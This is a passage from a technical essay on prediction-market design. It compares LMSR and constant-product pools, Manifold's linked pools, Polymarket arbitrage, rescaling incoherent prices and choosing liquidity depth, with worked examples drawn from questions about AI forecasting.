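To lower the answer from 1% to 0.1%, a trader buys equal numbers of YES shares in the other 19 answers, which is the same as buying NO shares in this one. The answer's own shares stay in the pool, so the balance x grows by exactly the amount she pays, 43,129 − 4,798 = 38,331 units. She receives one bundle of the other 19 for each unit she pays, plus the 100.5 bundles by which z falls. These extra bundles are her profit if she is right. A trader who raises the answer from 0.1% to 1% makes the same trade in reverse.

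| Subsidy of 1,000 units, 20 answers | LMSR | Constant-product pool |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up in lowering one answer from 1% to 0.1% | 769 | 38,331 |
| Profit if the answer loses | 3.0 | 100.5 |
| Profit as a share of the money tied up | 0.39% | 0.26% |
| Cost of raising it from 0.1% to 1% | 3.0 | 100.5 |
| Profit if the answer wins | 769 | 38,331 |

Under the LMSR, every tenfold reduction in a price costs 769 units. In the pool, each one costs about nine times as much as the one before, because the balance of an unlikely answer grows almost in inverse proportion to its price.

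This depth makes a low price harder to push up. Someone who wants to double an answer from 1% to 2%, as a joke or to get attention, pays 33 units in the pool and 3.4 under the LMSR. The traders who lowered the price paid for the extra depth, since the sponsor puts in 1,000 units either way. With the other answers priced equally, those traders must have added about 42,000 units to bring this one from 5% to 0.1%, compared with 1,306 under the LMSR.

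A trader who thinks a long shot is overpriced needs 50 times as much money as under the LMSR and earns a lower rate of return on it. Even lowering the price from 5% to 1%, the first step, takes 3,798 units instead of 537. An unlikely scenario that opens at 5% because the list has 20 answers is therefore more likely to stay near 5%.

### Favourites and long shots in the same pool

The figure of 38,331 units applies only while the other 19 answers are equal. If one answer is at 81% and the other 19 are at 1% each, the pool holds about 15 shares of the favourite and 1,246 of every other answer, and the cost of a correction depends on how the trader makes it.

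| Lowering prices from 1% to 0.1% | LMSR: cost and profit | Pool: cost and profit |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, the other 19 equal | 769 and 3.0 | 38,331 and 100.5 |
| One answer, with a favourite at 81% | 769 and 3.0 | 3,316 and 10.5 |
| All 19 long shots, by buying the favourite | 769 and 64 | 165 and 13.9 |

Buying the favourite is cheap because the trader's money raises 19 balances at once. Her 165 units increase each balance by only 13%, but together the increases would multiply the product by more than ten, so the pool must release most of its remaining shares in the favourite to keep the product constant.

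A single pool is therefore deep for bets on one long shot and shallow for bets on a favourite. A trader with 246 units can raise one answer from 5% to 81%, which would cost 537 units under the LMSR, and the purchase also lowers each of the other 19 answers to 1%. Very low prices on many answers in such a pool may result from one modest bet on the leader.

A bet on one answer also changes the odds between the other answers, even when the trader has no view on them. Take a pool with 100 shares of answer A, 100 of B and 400 of C, so that A and B are priced at 44% each and C at 11%. If someone spends 100 units on A, the balances of B and C rise to 200 and 500, and their prices fall to 15.6% and 6.3%. The odds of B against C drop from 4 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. The LMSR would have kept them at 4 to 1, as Hanson's modularity theorem requires. In the pool, every purchase of a third answer moves the odds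 between B and C closer to even.

A sponsor could open such a pool at unequal prices, without leftover shares, by giving each answer a weight equal to its opening price. The pool would then keep constant the product of its share counts, each raised to the power of its answer's weight. But Kliemann reports that no successful version of Manifold's method existed for more than two outcomes, and Manifold runs a separate YES/NO pool for each answer. Gnosis notes that a constant-product pool, unlike the LMSR, has no simple formula for buying several outcomes at once, so Gnosis's contract sells only one at a time.

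### Why pools and cost functions are the same thing

The LMSR takes in cash and uses a formula for the total paid, while the constant-product pool swaps shares and uses a formula for its balances. The pool is a constant-function market maker (CFMM), meaning that it keeps some function of its balances fixed, in this case their product. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2024) proved that every well-behaved market maker that uses one kind of formula has an equivalent that uses the other kind and offers exactly the same trades.

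The complete set links the two. It is worth exactly one unit of cash, so a trader can pay c complete sets instead of c units of cash, which makes every purchase a swap of shares for shares.

For the LMSR, the conversion takes two lines. Suppose the till holds C units and traders hold qᵢ shares of each answer. If the program turns all the cash into complete sets and hands out the shares it has sold, it keeps rᵢ = C − qᵢ shares of answer i. The LMSR's price was exp((qᵢ − C)/b), which is now exp(−rᵢ/b). Prices add up to 1, so the LMSR is the pool that keeps

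exp(−r₁/b) + exp(−r₂/b) + … + exp(−rₙ/b) = 1.

In the standard example, this pool also starts with 1,000 shares of every answer. When an answer's price is 1%, this pool holds 1,537 shares of it, compared with 4,798 in the constant-product pool. At 0.1%, the balances are 2,306 and 43,129.

In the other direction, one starts with a pool and asks how much money it must have received to have sold certain numbers of shares. The answer is the amount c that puts the pool back on its curve, once c complete sets have come in and the sold shares have gone out. For a two-outcome constant-product pool that starts with k shares of each kind, this gives the cost function

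C = ½(q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)).

Alice's trade fits this formula. With k = 10, C is 10 before she buys and ½(15 + √625) = 20 after she buys 15 YES shares, so she pays $10. Frongillo and colleagues credit Manifold, among others, with helping to work out the formula.

The theorem shows that any pool meeting four conditions contains a scoring rule that rewards honest reports, although none of the conditions is about forecasting. Traders must be able to exchange any bundle of shares for some amount of any other. The market maker must not offer a trade when it also offers a strictly better one. Splitting a trade into parts must make no difference. A trader who repeats a trade must not get a better rate the second time.

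The scoring rule inside the two-outcome constant-product pool pays −k√((1 − r)/r), where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. With a subsidy of 1,000 units, it can be set beside the logarithmic rule:

| Probability given to what happened | Logarithmic score | Constant-product score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 1% | −6,644 | −9,950 |
| 0.1% | −9,966 | −31,607 |

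The penalty for a confident mistake is far larger under the constant-product rule, so a trader needs a lot of money to push a price in its pool towards zero.

The equivalence also lets designers carry useful features from one design to the other. Kliemann explains that a new sponsor can add money to a running LMSR by increasing every balance and b by the same percentage, which leaves the ratios rᵢ/b, and therefore the prices, unchanged. Gnosis had written that adding money was difficult because b has no simple formula in terms of the balances, but this method doesn't need one. Frongillo and colleagues show, for a broad family of pools, that a fee paid into the pool increases its depth after every trade. This eases a problem Othman and Sandholm had in the Gates Hillman market, where depth couldn't grow with trading. Manifold has described adding trading fees to its pools in this way.

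A sponsor may also want to choose the range of prices at which her money provides liquidity. Manifold (2022) drafted a version of its pool that would let people commit money to a chosen range of probabilities, but had not built it by December 2022. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning* (2023) extends the idea to any number of outcomes. Each provider submits her own cost function, which describes how much liquidity she offers at every set of prices, and the protocol calculates the deposit she must make.

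### A pool matched to the way news arrives

When news arrives, a pool's price stays where the last trade left it. The first traders to react buy at the old price, and the pool loses the difference. Economists call this cost loss-versus-rebalancing. A sponsor can think of it as the fee she pays traders to correct the price. The pm-AMM, which the investment firm Paradigm published in 2024, spreads this loss evenly over all prices.

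Moallemi and Robinson start from a model of how the price of an outcome moves. Imagine a game of 1,001 coin flips, where YES wins if there are more heads than tails. The price depends on the current lead and on how many flips remain. A single flip hardly matters early on, or when one side is far ahead, but it matters a great deal in a close game near the end. In the continuous version, the lead is a random walk Z with volatility σ, and the price is

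Φ(Z/(σ√(T − t))),

where T − t is the time left and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

A pool is uniform for such a model if, at any moment, its expected rate of loss, as a percentage of its current value, is the same at every price. The constant-product pool is not uniform: by a formula in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, its percentage rate of loss is 2.8 times as high at a price of 1% as at 50%, and 4.5 times as high at 0.1%. Prices near zero move less in the model, but the value of the pool's holdings shrinks even more.

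The pool that passes the test sets its price at Φ((n − y)/L), where L measures its size, and keeps

(n − y)Φ((n − y)/L) + Lφ((n − y)/L) − n = 0,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. It has more depth around 50% than its rivals and less near zero and one. The difference is large for long shots, as a comparison of three yes/no markets shows, each opened at 50% with 1,000 units:

| Lowering the price from 1% to 0.1% | Money tied up | Profit if right |
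|---|---|---|
| Constant-product pool | 21,657 | 69 |
| LMSR | 3,322 | 13 |
| pm-AMM | 1,907 | 7.8 |

A sceptic needs the least money to move the price in the pm-AMM, but an enthusiast can also move it back for 7.8 units. Moallemi and Robinson designed it to make losses predictable for the people who fund the pool. A sponsor who mainly cares whether an unlikely event deserves 1% or 0.1% might prefer to put more of her money in that range.

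The basic version still loses money faster as the deadline approaches, and eventually loses everything. A second version gradually withdraws money, shrinking L in proportion to √(T − t). It loses money at a constant expected rate, and its funders expect to get half their money back. On a ten-year question, its depth would fall to half its starting level after seven and a half years.

All of this depends on the random-walk model, which Moallemi and Robinson say doesn't suit a one-time surprise such as an earthquake. A question about whether a measure of AI progress will pass a threshold may resemble the coin game, but a sudden international halt to AI development is more like the earthquake.

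*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making* (2026) shows that which pool spreads its losses evenly depends on the model of price movements. It finds a matching uniform pool for a broad class of price movements, and price movements that suit each of a large class of pools. The constant-product pool is uniform when the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are equally volatile at every price, which happens when evidence arrives in many small, independent pieces. If opinion about an AI scenario shifts in this way, the constant-product pool already spreads its losses evenly and the pm-AMM doesn't. Nobody has yet fitted these models to the price history of long-running AI questions, so there is little basis for choosing between them.

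The theory covers only two outcomes, and the 2026 paper leaves questions with more outcomes to future work. A sponsor could give each of 20 scenarios its own pm-AMM, but would need another mechanism to keep their prices consistent.

The pm-AMM is also still little used. A developer has put Moallemi and Robinson's second version on the Solana blockchain and calls it the first production implementation, but the program runs on Solana's test network.

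### Sharing one reserve between questions

Every market maker described so far can pay all winners in full, so a YES share sold at 5 cents ties up 95 cents of somebody else's money. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* examines whether one reserve could back many unlikely events at once. Sharing a reserve alone achieves little if the seller must always be able to pay in full, because she has to prepare for every event happening. At a price of 5 cents, a $100 reserve still supports only about 105 shares.

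The proposed market maker instead accepts a small chance of paying winners only part of what they are owed. In a calculation with 100 independent events, each with a 2% chance, one dollar of reserve backs about 55 dollars of claims. But unlike the LMSR and the constant-product pool, this market maker refuses trades that would make its total risk too large, and its winning shares are not guaranteed to pay one unit.

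It also needs someone to supply the probabilities, including the chance that several events happen together. Results from 907 settled markets on rare events were consistent with independence, but those markets covered many unrelated subjects. Unlikely AI scenarios in different questions could easily share a cause, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, and then the same reserve would support far fewer claims. Because the probabilities are an input, this design can add depth to a price that traders have found elsewhere, but it is poorly suited to finding one.

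## Making the prices add up to 100%

The LMSR and the single constant-product pool each price all the answers with one formula, so their prices add up to 1 after every trade. Manifold and Polymarket instead let people trade each answer separately. A trader who buys YES shares of the plateau raises its price, but the other 19 prices don't change until a person or a program trades those answers.

A set of prices is coherent if one consistent forecaster could hold all of them as probabilities. When exactly one listed answer will win, coherent prices add up to 100%. Bookmakers call any excess over 100% the overround.

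### How a wrong total creates a sure profit

If the prices total less than 1, a trader can buy complete sets for less than the sets will pay out. At a total of 0.96, she earns 4 units on every 100 sets.

Now suppose the 20 answers in the standard example cost 0.053 each, a total of 1.06. A trader pays 100 units for 100 newly created complete sets and sells every share for a total of 106, a profit of 0.06 per set. She could also buy one NO share of each answer at 0.947 apiece, or 18.94 in all. Exactly 19 of the 20 pay out 1 unit each, so she again makes 0.06 per set, but she ties up almost 19 units to earn it unless the site releases the money she cannot lose.

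Traders call a sure profit of this kind arbitrage. The trader's purchases raise low prices and her sales lower high ones, so the total moves back towards 100%. She doesn't need an opinion about AI to do this, and coherent prices don't have to reflect one. For example, twenty answers priced at 5% each add up to 100% even if nobody has thought about the question.

### Manifold's pari-mutuel system

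Manifold first used a pari-mutuel system, in which all stakes go into one pot and the winners divide it, as at a racetrack. Manifold kept this system for questions with many answers after yes/no questions had moved to pools in 2022. Grugett, in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, gives the formulas for two answers. On a longer list, if bettors hold qᵢ shares of answer i, the pot contains

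C = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²),

and the site displays the price

pᵢ = qᵢ² / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

The next share of answer i costs qᵢ/C, which is √pᵢ. If betting stopped at once and the answer won, each of its shares would pay out C/qᵢ, or 1/√pᵢ. A bettor therefore breaks even on average if the answer's chance of winning is pᵢ, which is why Manifold could show pᵢ as a probability.

The prices add up to 1 by construction, but a bettor doesn't know in advance what she will be paid. Suppose she stakes 1 unit on an answer at 1% and gets ten shares. If nobody else bets and the answer wins, she receives 100 units. If others bet on it too and the price is 25% when betting closes, she receives 20. If the price is close to 100% by then, she receives only 10. The first person to notice that an unlikely scenario is becoming likely loses most of her reward to later bettors, so she might do better to wait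 until just before the close to bet.

Bettors also could not bet against an answer on the older kind of list. They could lower its price only by staking money on other answers. The disliked answer kept its shares, so lowering its price from 1% to 0.1% meant making the pot √10 times as large. With 1,000 units in the pot, bettors would have had to add 2,162. According to the page for the Manifold question *When will Manifold Markets allow users to partially resolve multiple choice markets*, the newer kind of list, on which users can buy NO shares, dates from June 2023.

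The displayed prices also added up to less than 100%. Manifold put the question's creation fee, usually 100 mana, on a hidden answer called "Ante" and paid that money to the winners as a subsidy. With a 100-mana fee, the hidden answer's price is (100/C)², where C is the amount of mana in the pot. The visible answers therefore total 75% when the pot holds 200 mana and 99% when it holds 1,000. A reader who saw 75% might have concluded that outcomes missing from the list had a 25% chance, although the hidden answer could never win.

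### Linked pools

Manifold now gives every answer its own constant-product pool of YES and NO shares, and automatic trades keep the pools in line. Two conditions determine how the pools open. Let each of n pools hold Y YES shares and N NO shares. Each answer should start at 1/n, so

N/(Y + N) = 1/n, or Y = (n − 1)N.

The whole subsidy S should also reach the winners. If nobody trades, the winning answer's pool ends with Y shares that pay out, and each of the other n − 1 pools ends with N. Therefore

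Y + (n − 1)N = S.

The two terms on the left are equal, so Y = S/2 and N = S/(2(n − 1)). In the standard example, each pool opens with 500 YES shares and 26.3 NO shares.

Balances from a real question fit these formulas. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* lists the pools of a three-answer question with a subsidy of 1,000, after traders had moved it to 80%, 10% and 10%. The first pool held 176.8 YES and 707.1 NO shares, and the other two each held 1,060.7 YES and 117.9 NO. In each pool, the YES and NO balances multiply to about 125,000, as do the predicted opening balances of 500 and 250.

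Suppose a trader bets 100 units on answer A when a three-answer question opens. In A's pool alone, she would get 243 YES shares and raise the price from 33.3% to 49.5%. The three prices would then total 116%. To bring them back to 100%, the program buys equal numbers of NO shares in all three answers. Exactly two answers will lose, so a set of one NO share in each answer is worth 2 units, but at these prices it costs only about 1.84. The program exchanges the sets for cash and spends the gain on more YES shares for the trader. She ends up with 259 shares instead of 243, A settles at 43.9%, and the other two fall to 28.0% each.

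Manifold describes the same trade as a conversion. With n answers, one NO share in each answer except A pays the same as one YES share of A plus n − 2 units of cash. The program can therefore buy NO shares from the other answers' pools, convert them into YES shares of A, and return the cash, so the trader never has to put up that cash in the meantime.

Manifold's code uses the same correction when a user adds an answer to an existing list. A comment in *create-answer-cpmm.ts* describes what happens once the prices total more than 1: "Bet it down equally." Because no trader has bought anything in this case, the gain goes into the subsidy.

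Linked pools behave differently from both single-formula markets when prices are near zero:

| 20 answers, subsidy of 1,000 | LMSR | Single pool | Linked pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one answer from 1% to 0.1%, the others equal: cost | 769 | 38,331 | 2,487 |
| Profit if right | 3.0 | 100.5 | 7.9 |
| Lower 19 answers from 1% to 0.1% by buying the favourite: cost | 769 | 165 | 2,929 |
| Profit if right | 64 | 13.9 | 190 |

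To lower one answer, the trader puts 2,484 of the 2,487 units into that answer's pool, and the automatic trades in the other 19 pools account for the rest. She earns 0.32% if she is right, about the same as under the other two formulas. Buying the favourite is a far better use of her money. Without the conversion, she would need about 47,200 units to lower the 19 pools one by one.

The automatic trades also affect some answers more than others. When someone buys a small amount of one answer, the price p of every other answer falls in proportion to (p(1 − p))^(3/2). As a percentage of its own price, an answer at 25% falls 3.3 times as much as one at 1%, and about ten times as much as one at 0.1%. Under the LMSR, all of them would fall by the same percentage. So if good news for one scenario attracts a buyer, mid-priced answers account for most of the offsetting fall and long shots hardly move,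 even if the news made every other scenario equally less plausible.

### Order books and arbitrageurs

Polymarket runs a separate order book for each answer, so the total of the prices depends on its traders. Buying one share of every answer costs the sum of the lowest offers to sell, and selling one share of every answer brings in the sum of the highest offers to buy. Arbitrage is possible only if the first sum is below $1 or the second is above $1.

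If each of 20 answers had a buyer at 4 cents and a seller at 7 cents, Polymarket would display 5.5% for each, or 110% in all. But a full set would cost $1.40 to buy from other traders and sell for only 80 cents, so nobody could profit from the excess. Each extra answer adds another gap between buying and selling prices, so the displayed total of a long list can stray further from 100% before anyone has a reason to correct it.

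According to lecture notes for *CS269I*, a course on incentives in computer science, the prices of two opposing shares will always total very nearly 1 because traders quickly take any easy profit. With more than two outcomes, the total has sometimes strayed further from 1. In *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2014) followed the betting exchanges Intrade and Betfair through the 2012 American election. In Intrade's market on who would finish second in the New Hampshire Republican primary, there were several times in the week before the vote, and again on the day, when a trader could have sold one share of every candidate for a total of more than $1. The total peaked at $1.082. Just after the polls closed, one candidate's price collapsed before his rival's had risen, and a complete set briefly cost 59.1 cents.

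Rothschild and Pennock think such gaps appear because traders watch the main contest when news breaks and neglect the lesser ones. The gaps were usually tiny. On one August day, a trader could have sold 26 complete sets of contracts on the presidential candidates for $1.003 each, for a total profit of eight cents.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), searched for the same thing on Polymarket. They covered questions that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, including 1,578 lists on which only one answer could win. For each list, they added up the average prices of completed trades and looked for totals at least 5 cents away from $1, ignoring periods when any share cost more than 95 cents. They found such a total at least once in 662 lists (42%).

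That figure is probably too high. If nobody traded a share, Saguillo and colleagues carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours and then set it to zero. On a list of 20 answers at 5 cents each, two answers that went untraded for longer than that would lower the measured total to 90 cents, though nobody could have bought a set at that price. This error affects long lists of unlikely outcomes most.

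The profits traders took are better evidence. Saguillo and colleagues matched each account's trades within windows of about an hour and estimated $39.6 million in arbitrage profits over the year. About $29.0 million of this, or 73%, came from lists with several answers, and almost all the rest came from mismatches between the prices of YES and NO shares of a single answer. On the lists, traders made $17.3 million by buying NO shares and $11.1 million by buying YES shares, so totals above 100% were the larger source of profit. Ten accounts made $8.2 million, and the biggest accounts traded so often that they were probably run by programs.

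These sums are also estimates. In a summary of the study, *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions*, Saguillo and colleagues call them an upper bound because they assumed that traders held every position until settlement. A reader who tried to reproduce the results wrote that the profit per dollar looked much lower.

Some of the profits were not certain, either. Saguillo and colleagues counted a trader as having covered all the answers even if she left out the least likely ones. Someone who buys YES shares of everything except a 1% answer loses her whole stake if that answer wins. Such a trader also corrects only the prices of the leading answers, so the total can return to 100% without anyone checking the prices of the unlikely ones.

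One possible reason that prices total more than 100% is that people like to buy YES. *Study's Finding* (Edelstein, 2026) reports on Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara's analysis of 41.6 million Kalshi trades. On questions about a named person or company, traders bought YES about 61% of the time, and YES won about 32% of the time. The difference doesn't prove that YES was overpriced, since a cheap share can lose often and still be worth its price. But if buyers favour YES on every answer in a list, they push up every price and therefore the total.

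Rothschild and Pennock propose that the exchange run a single auction for the whole list of answers, accepting any group of orders that cannot cost it money under any outcome. Suppose three people offer 40, 35 and 27 cents for YES shares of the three answers to a question, and nobody wants to sell. With separate order books, all three have to wait for a seller. In a joint auction, their bids add up to $1.02 for a complete set, so the exchange creates one and gives each of them a share. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the matching orders quickly even with a few thousand answers. The rewards would then go to people who know something about the question, whereas separate books give some of that money to whoever adds up the prices fastest.

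### Rescaling the prices afterwards

Someone who wants to quote probabilities from an incoherent list often divides every price by the total. This is a reasonable habit, but it assumes that every price is wrong by the same percentage. Suppose a favourite stands at 60% and ten long shots at 5% each, for a total of 110%. Other corrections also bring the total back to 100%:

| Method | Favourite | Each long shot |
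|---|---|---|
| Divide every price by 1.1 | 54.5% | 4.5% |
| Subtract the same number of points from each | 59.1% | 4.1% |
| Buy equal numbers of NO shares in separate LMSR markets | 56.5% | 4.4% |
| Buy equal numbers of NO shares in equal constant-product pools | 54.4% | 4.6% |
| Blame the long shots for the whole excess | 60.0% | 4.0% |

*A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock) provides the theory behind the two rows that involve buying NO shares. Every cost function has its own measure of the distance between two sets of prices, and a trader's guaranteed profit is at least the distance from the current prices to the nearest coherent set. A market maker that makes the trades itself to remove this profit moves its prices towards that set. The nearest set depends on the cost function, so two market makers with different cost functions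 can start from the same incoherent prices and finish with different probabilities.

The right correction depends on why the total is wrong. If a fee raises every price by the same percentage, dividing by the total removes it exactly. If traders overpay mainly for cheap shares, the long shots' prices should be cut by a larger percentage than the others. If the cause is the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, the reader should check the order book to see which side's total is further from $1. Rothschild and Pennock sampled the 2012 presidential contracts each day at noon and found that the sellers' total was further from $1 on 153 days and the buyers' total on 100. On one evening in the 2012 Indiana Senate race, buyers' offers totaled $0.970 and sellers' offers totaled $1.147. The midpoints total 106%, mostly because the sellers' offers were so high, so the buyers' offers may be a better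 starting point.

A total below 100% can also mean that the list is incomplete. Betfair did not always include "Other", so every listed candidate could lose. If the answers total 90% because an unlisted scenario has a 10% chance, rescaling raises the listed scenarios above the chances traders gave them.

When answers overlap, their prices shouldn't be made to add up to 100%. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a market on why OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Traders largely agreed on an explanation, but they had spread it over several differently worded answers, and the market's creator had promised to count every true answer as correct. Dividing each price by the total would make each version of the shared explanation look unlikely.

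Other sites require the probabilities to add up to 100% before they accept a forecast. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without betting, does this for multiple-choice questions, and *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a button that adjusts the numbers for the user. If a forecaster presses the button without checking the small numbers, those numbers come from the adjustment rule rather than her own judgment.

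### Related questions in separate markets

Many AI questions are logically connected even when they aren't answers on the same list. Suppose one market prices "AI reaches the milestone before 2028" at 35% and another prices "before 2030" at 30%. These prices are incoherent, because anything that happens before 2028 also happens before 2030. A trader can buy 100 NO shares in the first market for 65 units and 100 YES shares in the second for 30. She pays 95 units in total and collects 200 if the milestone arrives in 2028 or 2029, and 100 otherwise.

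Even a single list may not enforce this rule. A Manifold user asked for the rule in *When will Manifold implement question format for predicting dates?*, noting that multiple-choice questions at the time let an earlier deadline have a higher price than a later one.

Doty (2026) proved in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* that a strategy yields a sure profit exactly when a matching inequality holds for every possible assignment of probabilities. In the example, the inequality is that the chance of "before 2028" never exceeds the chance of "before 2030". Finding all such inequalities is hard. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock point out that no fast method is known even for deciding whether two complicated claims can both be true.

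Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search for dependent markets among 46,360 pairs of political markets that settled on the day of the 2024 American election. The model labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent, but after further checks only 13 met the strict definition, under which some answers in one market win exactly when certain answers in the other do. For example, one market might be on which party wins and the other on the margin of victory. Traders made about $95,000 from these pairs, or 0.2% of all the arbitrage profits in the study. The definition leaves out one-way connections, such as those between different deadlines for the same event, which are probably the most common kind among AI questions. The small profit is therefore weak evidence that prices in separate AI markets are consistent with each other.

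Hanson's single LMSR market over all combinations would remove the problem, but it becomes impossible to compute for large numbers of questions. As a compromise, Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock combined small, separate LMSR markets with a program that looks for certain kinds of contradiction and makes trades to remove them. They tested this design on more than 300,000 probability judgments that 16,000 people had made about the 2008 American election, treating each judgment as a trader with a fixed budget. On ten states, the design forecast better than unconnected markets at all but the smallest budgets and about as well as the single market. With all fifty states, the single market was too large to run. The market maker kept the gains from its automatic trades, which reduced its losses.

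On Manifold, users have to connect separate questions themselves. In *Automatic Manifold arbitrage*, a user offered 1,000 mana for a program that would do this, and another replied that the site should do it. In a similar thread, *Arb bots for confident markets*, a trader said the larger obstacle was tying up money that could earn much more in other bets.

Prices can disagree for months even when much more money is at stake. The contract on Barack Obama's re-election differed by over five percentage points between Intrade and Betfair on 64 of the last 85 days of the 2012 campaign. Rothschild and Pennock put $3,686 into trades on both sides of such gaps, earned 6.38% over three months and had no measurable effect on the prices. They suspect that small traders feared losing money if an exchange failed, and that large firms thought a profit of perhaps $20,000 wasn't worth the trouble. The fear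 had some basis, since Intrade froze all accounts in March 2013 and did not refund everyone until that November. One trader also supplied 35% of the money backing Mitt Romney on Intrade in the last two weeks of the campaign, although the same bets were 20–25% cheaper on Betfair.

Those contracts were identical for practical purposes, but two markets on "artificial general intelligence by 2030" seldom are, because their creators define the term differently and may judge borderline cases differently. A ten-point gap between the two prices could be an error or could reflect the different wording. A trader who buys YES in one market and NO in the other can lose both bets.

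One remedy is to create extra markets that tie the existing ones together. *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* (2026) suggests this for technological milestones, where the time until a milestone is the time until a preliminary step plus the time from that step to the milestone. A market that lists every pair of dates would let traders, or their programs, check all three forecasts against each other. But the number of pairs grows fast. With ten possible years for each event, and the preliminary step never coming later than the milestone, there are 55 pairs. At equal prices, each opens at 1.8%, and the sponsor's money is spread across all 55.

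## How much money stands behind each outcome

When choosing b, the sponsor of an LMSR market has to balance the risk that one trader can push prices around against the risk that prices barely move from where they opened. Li and Vaughan (2013) write in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* that people treat this choice as "a black art" in practice.

### Where the error comes from

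*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2017) splits the gap between a market's price and the true probability into sampling error, market-maker bias and convergence error.

Sampling error arises because each trader has a noisy estimate of the truth, so even the price they would reach by trading among themselves would be somewhat wrong. If their errors are independent, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of traders, so four times as many traders would halve it. People who forecast AI tend to read the same reports, so their errors are probably not independent, and the analysis doesn't cover that case.

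Market-maker bias is the difference between the price traders would reach among themselves and the price at which they stop trading with the market maker. Convergence error is the distance between the current price and that stopping price. The sponsor's choice of b affects both.

In the model, traders have exponential utility, the function that also produces the LMSR. The market maker therefore affects the price like one more trader who has a risk tolerance of b and always believes the opening prices. If the traders' risk tolerances add up to T, trading stops when prices reach a weighted geometric average of the traders' beliefs and the opening prices, rescaled to total 100%. The beliefs have a weight of T/(T + b), and the opening prices have a weight of b/(T + b).

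Suppose the standard example opens at 5% for each answer, and every trader believes that one answer deserves 81% and the other 19 deserve 1% each. Trading then stops at these prices:

| Traders' total tolerance, T | Favourite | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of b | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Equal to b | 32.1% | 3.6% |
| 9 times b | 73.3% | 1.4% |
| 99 times b | 80.3% | 1.04% |

When T is nine times b, the favourite's price is about 10% too low, but each long shot's price is 40% too high. All the traders agree in this example, so the error comes entirely from the market maker. Someone who sees an unlikely scenario at 3.6% can't tell whether traders believe that number or were unwilling to risk enough money to lower it.

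A smaller b reduces this bias but slows convergence. Each trader in turn buys or sells until she no longer wants to trade. If b is tiny, she reaches that point after trading only a few shares, and the next trader pulls the price back towards his own view. The price settles only after many rounds, when their holdings are large enough.

Dudík and colleagues simulated a market with five answers and ten traders, each with a risk tolerance of 1. At the convergence rate they report, the remaining price error falls to a tenth about every 330 trades when b is 0.07, and about every 2,300 trades when b is 0.01. A larger b gave the more accurate price with 100 trades, and a smaller b did with 1,000. They advise setting b in proportion to the total money traders are willing to spend. This is sensible, but a sponsor who opens a question about AI in 2036 can only guess at that total.

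### One market or twenty

Dudík and colleagues also compared a single LMSR over all the answers with a separate yes/no LMSR for each answer. With the same small b, the separate markets have one to two times the bias of the single market. If the sponsor adjusts b so that the biases match, neither design needs more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that making the prices add up to 100% adds little information, which somewhat surprised them.

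The result assumes that each trader has consistent beliefs about all the answers. Dudík and colleagues mention experimental evidence that the single market may do better when each trader knows about only some of the events. A list of AI scenarios seems closer to this second case, since an expert on chip factories may have no view on treaties.

The single market also has a lower worst-case loss. With 20 answers and b at 334, it can lose up to 1,000 units. Twenty separate markets with the same b that open at 50% each can lose up to 4,628 units in total, or 2,314 if half the b is enough to match the bias. Much of this difference comes from the opening prices. If the separate markets opened at 5% each and exactly one answer could win, they could lose at most 1,325 units.

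### What it pays to investigate a long shot

Depth also determines how much a trader can earn by investigating a scenario. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* gives the value of a two-outcome LMSR pool as b times the entropy of its prices. If the current price is right, this is also the amount the pool can expect to lose to informed traders before settlement. On a longer list, the same formula gives the expected profit of someone who finds out for certain whether one particular answer will win. With b at 334, the profits are:

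| Price of the answer | Expected profit from finding out |
|---|---|
| 50% | 231 units |
| 5% | 66 units |
| 1% | 18.7 units |
| 0.1% | 2.6 units |

If the market prices the scenario at 1%, she has one chance in a hundred of learning that it will happen, which would earn her 1,537 units. Otherwise she learns that it won't and earns 3.4 units. To raise her average earnings to 1,000 units, the sponsor would need a b of about 17,900 and could lose 53,500 units. An ordinary subsidy therefore pays much more for research into close contests than into unlikely scenarios.

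A constant-product pool reserves more of its money for trading at low prices than the LMSR does. In a yes/no market that opened at 50% with 1,000 units, the pool is still worth 199 units when the price falls to 1%, compared with 81 for the LMSR.

### Depth that grows with trading

After the Gates Hillman market, the researchers designed a version of the LMSR that doesn't fix b in advance. Li and Vaughan describe this liquidity-sensitive LMSR. It keeps the ordinary cost function but sets

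b = α(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ),

where α is a small number that the sponsor chooses. Every purchase adds to the total number of shares, so later trades move prices less.

The price of an answer is still the slope of the cost function, but b now changes with the number of shares too. Working out the slope gives

price of answer i = πᵢ + αH,

where πᵢ is the ordinary LMSR price at the current b, and H is the entropy of those ordinary prices. The same surcharge, αH, applies to every answer. The prices therefore total 1 + αnH. Entropy is greatest when all the answers are equal, so the highest possible total is 1 + αn ln n.

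For 20 answers and an overround of 5%, this means

α = 0.05/(20 × ln 20) ≈ 0.00083,

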